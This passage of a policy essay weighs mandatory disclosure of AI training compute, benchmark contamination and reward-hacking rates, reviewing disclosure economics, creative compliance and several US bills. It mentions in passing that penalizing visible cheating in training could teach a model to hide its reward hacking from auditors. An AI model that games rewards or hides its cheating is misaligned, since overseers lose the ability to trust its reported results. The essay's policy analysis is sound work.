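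Unraveling also fails when readers do not know how much evidence a sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). This fits contamination well, because a developer that never searched its training data has no overlap rate to report. Suppose publishing is free again but half of all developers have never searched. Developers that searched and found more than about 23% overlap can stay silent, because readers cannot distinguish them from those that never searched and assume a rate of about 23% for both. This benefits B, whose true rate is 40%. A law that required developers to publish only the results they already had would reward them for not searching, so a useful mandate has to require the search itself.

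The theory also requires that readers can verify the claims. Otherwise, B can claim 0% contamination. B could also report a low figure without lying, because a 13-gram search might find 2% where a search with embeddings would find 40%. If A used embeddings, it looks worse partly because it searched more thoroughly.

Evidence from other markets suggests that these problems are common. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes unraveling as often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of healthier food tend to disclose nutrition information voluntarily, while others often do not. Mandatory labels reveal the bad attributes and shift demand. The paper warns that AI companies can similarly choose what to include in their model cards.

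Some bad news does come out voluntarily. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this can happen systematically when readers don't know each sender's disclosure costs. The Allen Institute may be an example. It had already decided to release its data, so it had little more to lose when others found the ZebraLogic leak. A closed developer's silence also doesn't necessarily mean a high overlap rate, since the developer may just face higher disclosure costs.

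AI companies have a mixed record on voluntary disclosure. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to use shared benchmarks, tools and scripts to calculate the overlap between their training and test data. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort failed to spread because developers had too little incentive. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators, and several disclosed training compute for the first time. Much of this information must have been easy to disclose earlier. But far fewer companies agreed to submit reports the following year, so requests alone are not a dependable way to secure disclosure.

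None of this proves that a mandate is worthwhile. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat whether unraveling fails and whether a mandate is desirable as separate questions. The second depends on how good the required reports would be and what they would cost.

### Unverified reports and published checklists

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory reports would be reliable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that he does not know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, or that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find difficult to game if they chose to try. He accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. He still supports mandatory risk reports with independent audits, because voluntary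 reports have revealed alarming and embarrassing facts.

Casper and colleagues worry about "creative compliance", in which a company follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. All three disclosures are open to this. A developer can reduce its reported compute by moving work into exempt activities. If the law prescribes a 13-gram search, the developer can train on paraphrased test questions and truthfully report no overlap. It can also lower its published reward-hacking rate by penalizing the cheating it sees during training. The last is the most worrying, because the reported figure would improve as the problem became harder to detect.

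The proposed itemized reports would let an auditor challenge each exemption. Another remedy is to punish false reports. A U.S. House bill now before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would fine developers up to $1 million a day for knowingly false statements in their transparency reports. But the ban covers only subjects the report must include, so a developer that invented an overlap rate for an ordinary coding benchmark would not violate it.

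Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, thinks the law should not prescribe a testing method. It prefers competing verifiers that improve their methods over time and lose their licenses if their work proves unreliable. Zhang and colleagues would let developers choose their own method, but a developer could then choose the most lenient one. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring one standard search, so that readers can compare developers, and having an auditor spot-check the data with a method the developer does not know in advance.

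### Trade secrets

The main objection to the fourth premise comes from the companies. xAI argued in its lawsuit against California that describing its training data would reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish considers even a general statement about compute a competitive disadvantage. The objection is reasonable for compute, because a competitor that knows a model's training compute and its abilities can judge how efficient the developer's methods are. It is much weaker for overlap or reward-hacking rates, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

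Developers can also give sensitive facts to the government alone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) calls this differential disclosure and would let developers share some information only with particular agencies. In the voluntary version of its proposal, each developer could pay a deposit upfront and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

Two bills in Congress treat trade secrets differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove trade secrets from its public report, but would have to explain each redaction and send the complete version to the Department of Commerce. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not list trade secrets among its permitted reasons for redaction, which are security, public safety and compliance with federal law.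 However, the Federal Trade Commission would decide which facts companies had to publish and which they could submit to it privately.

Secrecy also hampers private checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Mowshowitz writes that the companies are doing good things but are not providing all of that access, because they have intellectual property to protect.

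### Small and open developers

A mandate could also burden companies with few staff. The industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in a House draft from June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, sets three levels of requirements. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. A developer would need an annual compliance audit only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a government-licensed verifier only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Beyer's bill would give small and new companies templates, technical help and three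 months without penalties.

Experience with the EU's training-data summaries suggests that small teams can manage some disclosure. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five early summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and failed only Microsoft's. It found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI at the time. The paper concludes that if small groups can publish these summaries, well-funded companies have no excuse not to. But checking for benchmark contamination is harder than writing a summary, because it requires searching the whole dataset for test questions.

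Spiesberger and colleagues' embedding search of Olmo 3's training data, including 1% of the pretraining data, took 384 processor-hours. Searching all the pretraining data would take at most 100 times as long, or 38,400 processor-hours. The Allen Institute used about 1.4 million processor-hours to develop the model, so the full search would add less than 3% to that total. Word matching would take far less computing time. Staff time is a separate expense, and reward-hacking audits need more of it because people have to check the flagged attempts.

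A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has a harder problem because it usually cannot search the original training data. Beyer's bill would deal with this sensibly by having the company link to the original developer's disclosures and report only on its own changes.

The same bill exempts any "fully open-source model" but does not define the term. If releasing the weights were enough to qualify, the exemption would have the same gap as the EU's, so the definition should require open training data too.

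### The best recipient for each fact

A mandate does not have to send everything to the same place. The four main options work differently for each fact:

| | Publication | Confidential filing with a regulator | Outside audit | Independent testing on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Corrects outside estimates, but helps competitors | Lets the regulator apply thresholds and compare developers | Checks the total against hardware and training records | Measures ability, not compute |
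| Contamination | Lets every reader adjust the score | Does not reach most people who use the score | Searches private data with several methods | Measures ability on new items, but not the overlap with old ones |
| Reward hacking | Lets every reader adjust the score, but encourages developers to make cheating less visible | Allows comparisons if developers use the same definitions | Examines rollouts and estimates how many hacks the developer missed | Detects cheating by the released model, but not during training |

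A regulator is the best recipient of detailed compute figures. It needs the exact total and the counting method to decide which duties apply, and it can compare developers' methods in confidence. For the public, a range such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to correct the worst outside estimates, and it would reveal little about a developer's efficiency.

Developers should publish the rate of overlap between training data and benchmark questions alongside their benchmark scores. Customers, researchers and journalists use those scores, and no regulator is likely to correct every result for them. Publishing overlap rates reveals few trade secrets, since a developer can report the rate, the score on uncontaminated questions and the method used to search for overlap without releasing its data. Audits and fresh tests can then expose developers whose reported rates are implausibly low.

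An outside auditor is the best choice for reviewing reward hacking during training. Someone has to read the rollouts to interpret the rate of reward hacking, but publishing them would expose the developer's training tasks. The auditor can also look for signs that the model has learned to hide its cheating. Developers should still publish corrected benchmark scores, along with the error rates of whoever reviewed the attempts.

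Auditors need supervision too, especially if the companies they examine choose and pay them. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a certifier that maximizes profit and finds that buyers learn only part of the truth. A regulator that wanted maximum transparency would make the certificate less precise, because more sellers would then seek certification and buyers would learn more overall. This result supports publishing broad ranges where disclosure is voluntary. It matters less under a mandate, since developers cannot opt out.

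### Proposals not yet adopted

None of the main US proposals follows this division. The FRONTIER Act's public report would cover largely the same subjects as California's and would not include a compute total, an overlap rate or a reward-hacking rate. The act's provisions for verifiers are more promising. Verifiers could demand any unredacted records and systems they reasonably needed, which might include rollouts, and would report to the Department of Commerce at least every six months. Their reports would have to describe any important restriction a company placed on their access. But they would assess how well the company controls catastrophic risk and would not correct its benchmark scores.

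The bill also lets the department raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. Algorithmic progress may require the opposite.

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a vote on a combined AI package in December. Another part of the original draft would override California's law on training-data summaries for three years, so the public could lose those summaries while gaining other disclosures.

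Beyer's bill comes closest to a public mandate on compute. It would require the Federal Trade Commission's rules to cover the computing power used to train and operate a model, as well as its performance on public benchmarks. Companies could comply through an ordinary system card. But the bill would not require them to report the rates of benchmark overlap with training data or of reward hacking, which readers need to interpret the scores.

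Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would rely on independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, and evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would also publish transparency reports for new models. In return, the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*).

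Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. His criticism most relevant to disclosure was that auditors without government licenses would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz collected Bullock's comments and those of other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's own framework, although the company had said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as that framework.

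Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised changes to the provisions on state law, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic was also preparing requirements for evaluators and looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks an evaluator likely to be lenient.

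The outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30 addresses part of this criticism. Under it, government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. The government could block a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in its safeguards.

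Amodei would also place independent evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. He had argued in September that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated training practices (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would adopt the idea too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). With full access, embedded evaluators could confirm a compute total, search the training data and read rollouts more directly than any other proposal would allow. How much the public learned would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

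Representative Greg Casar considers the whole approach inadequate and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even under such a ban, regulators would have to decide which models it covered, and they would again have to rely on compute totals or test results that developers could misreport.
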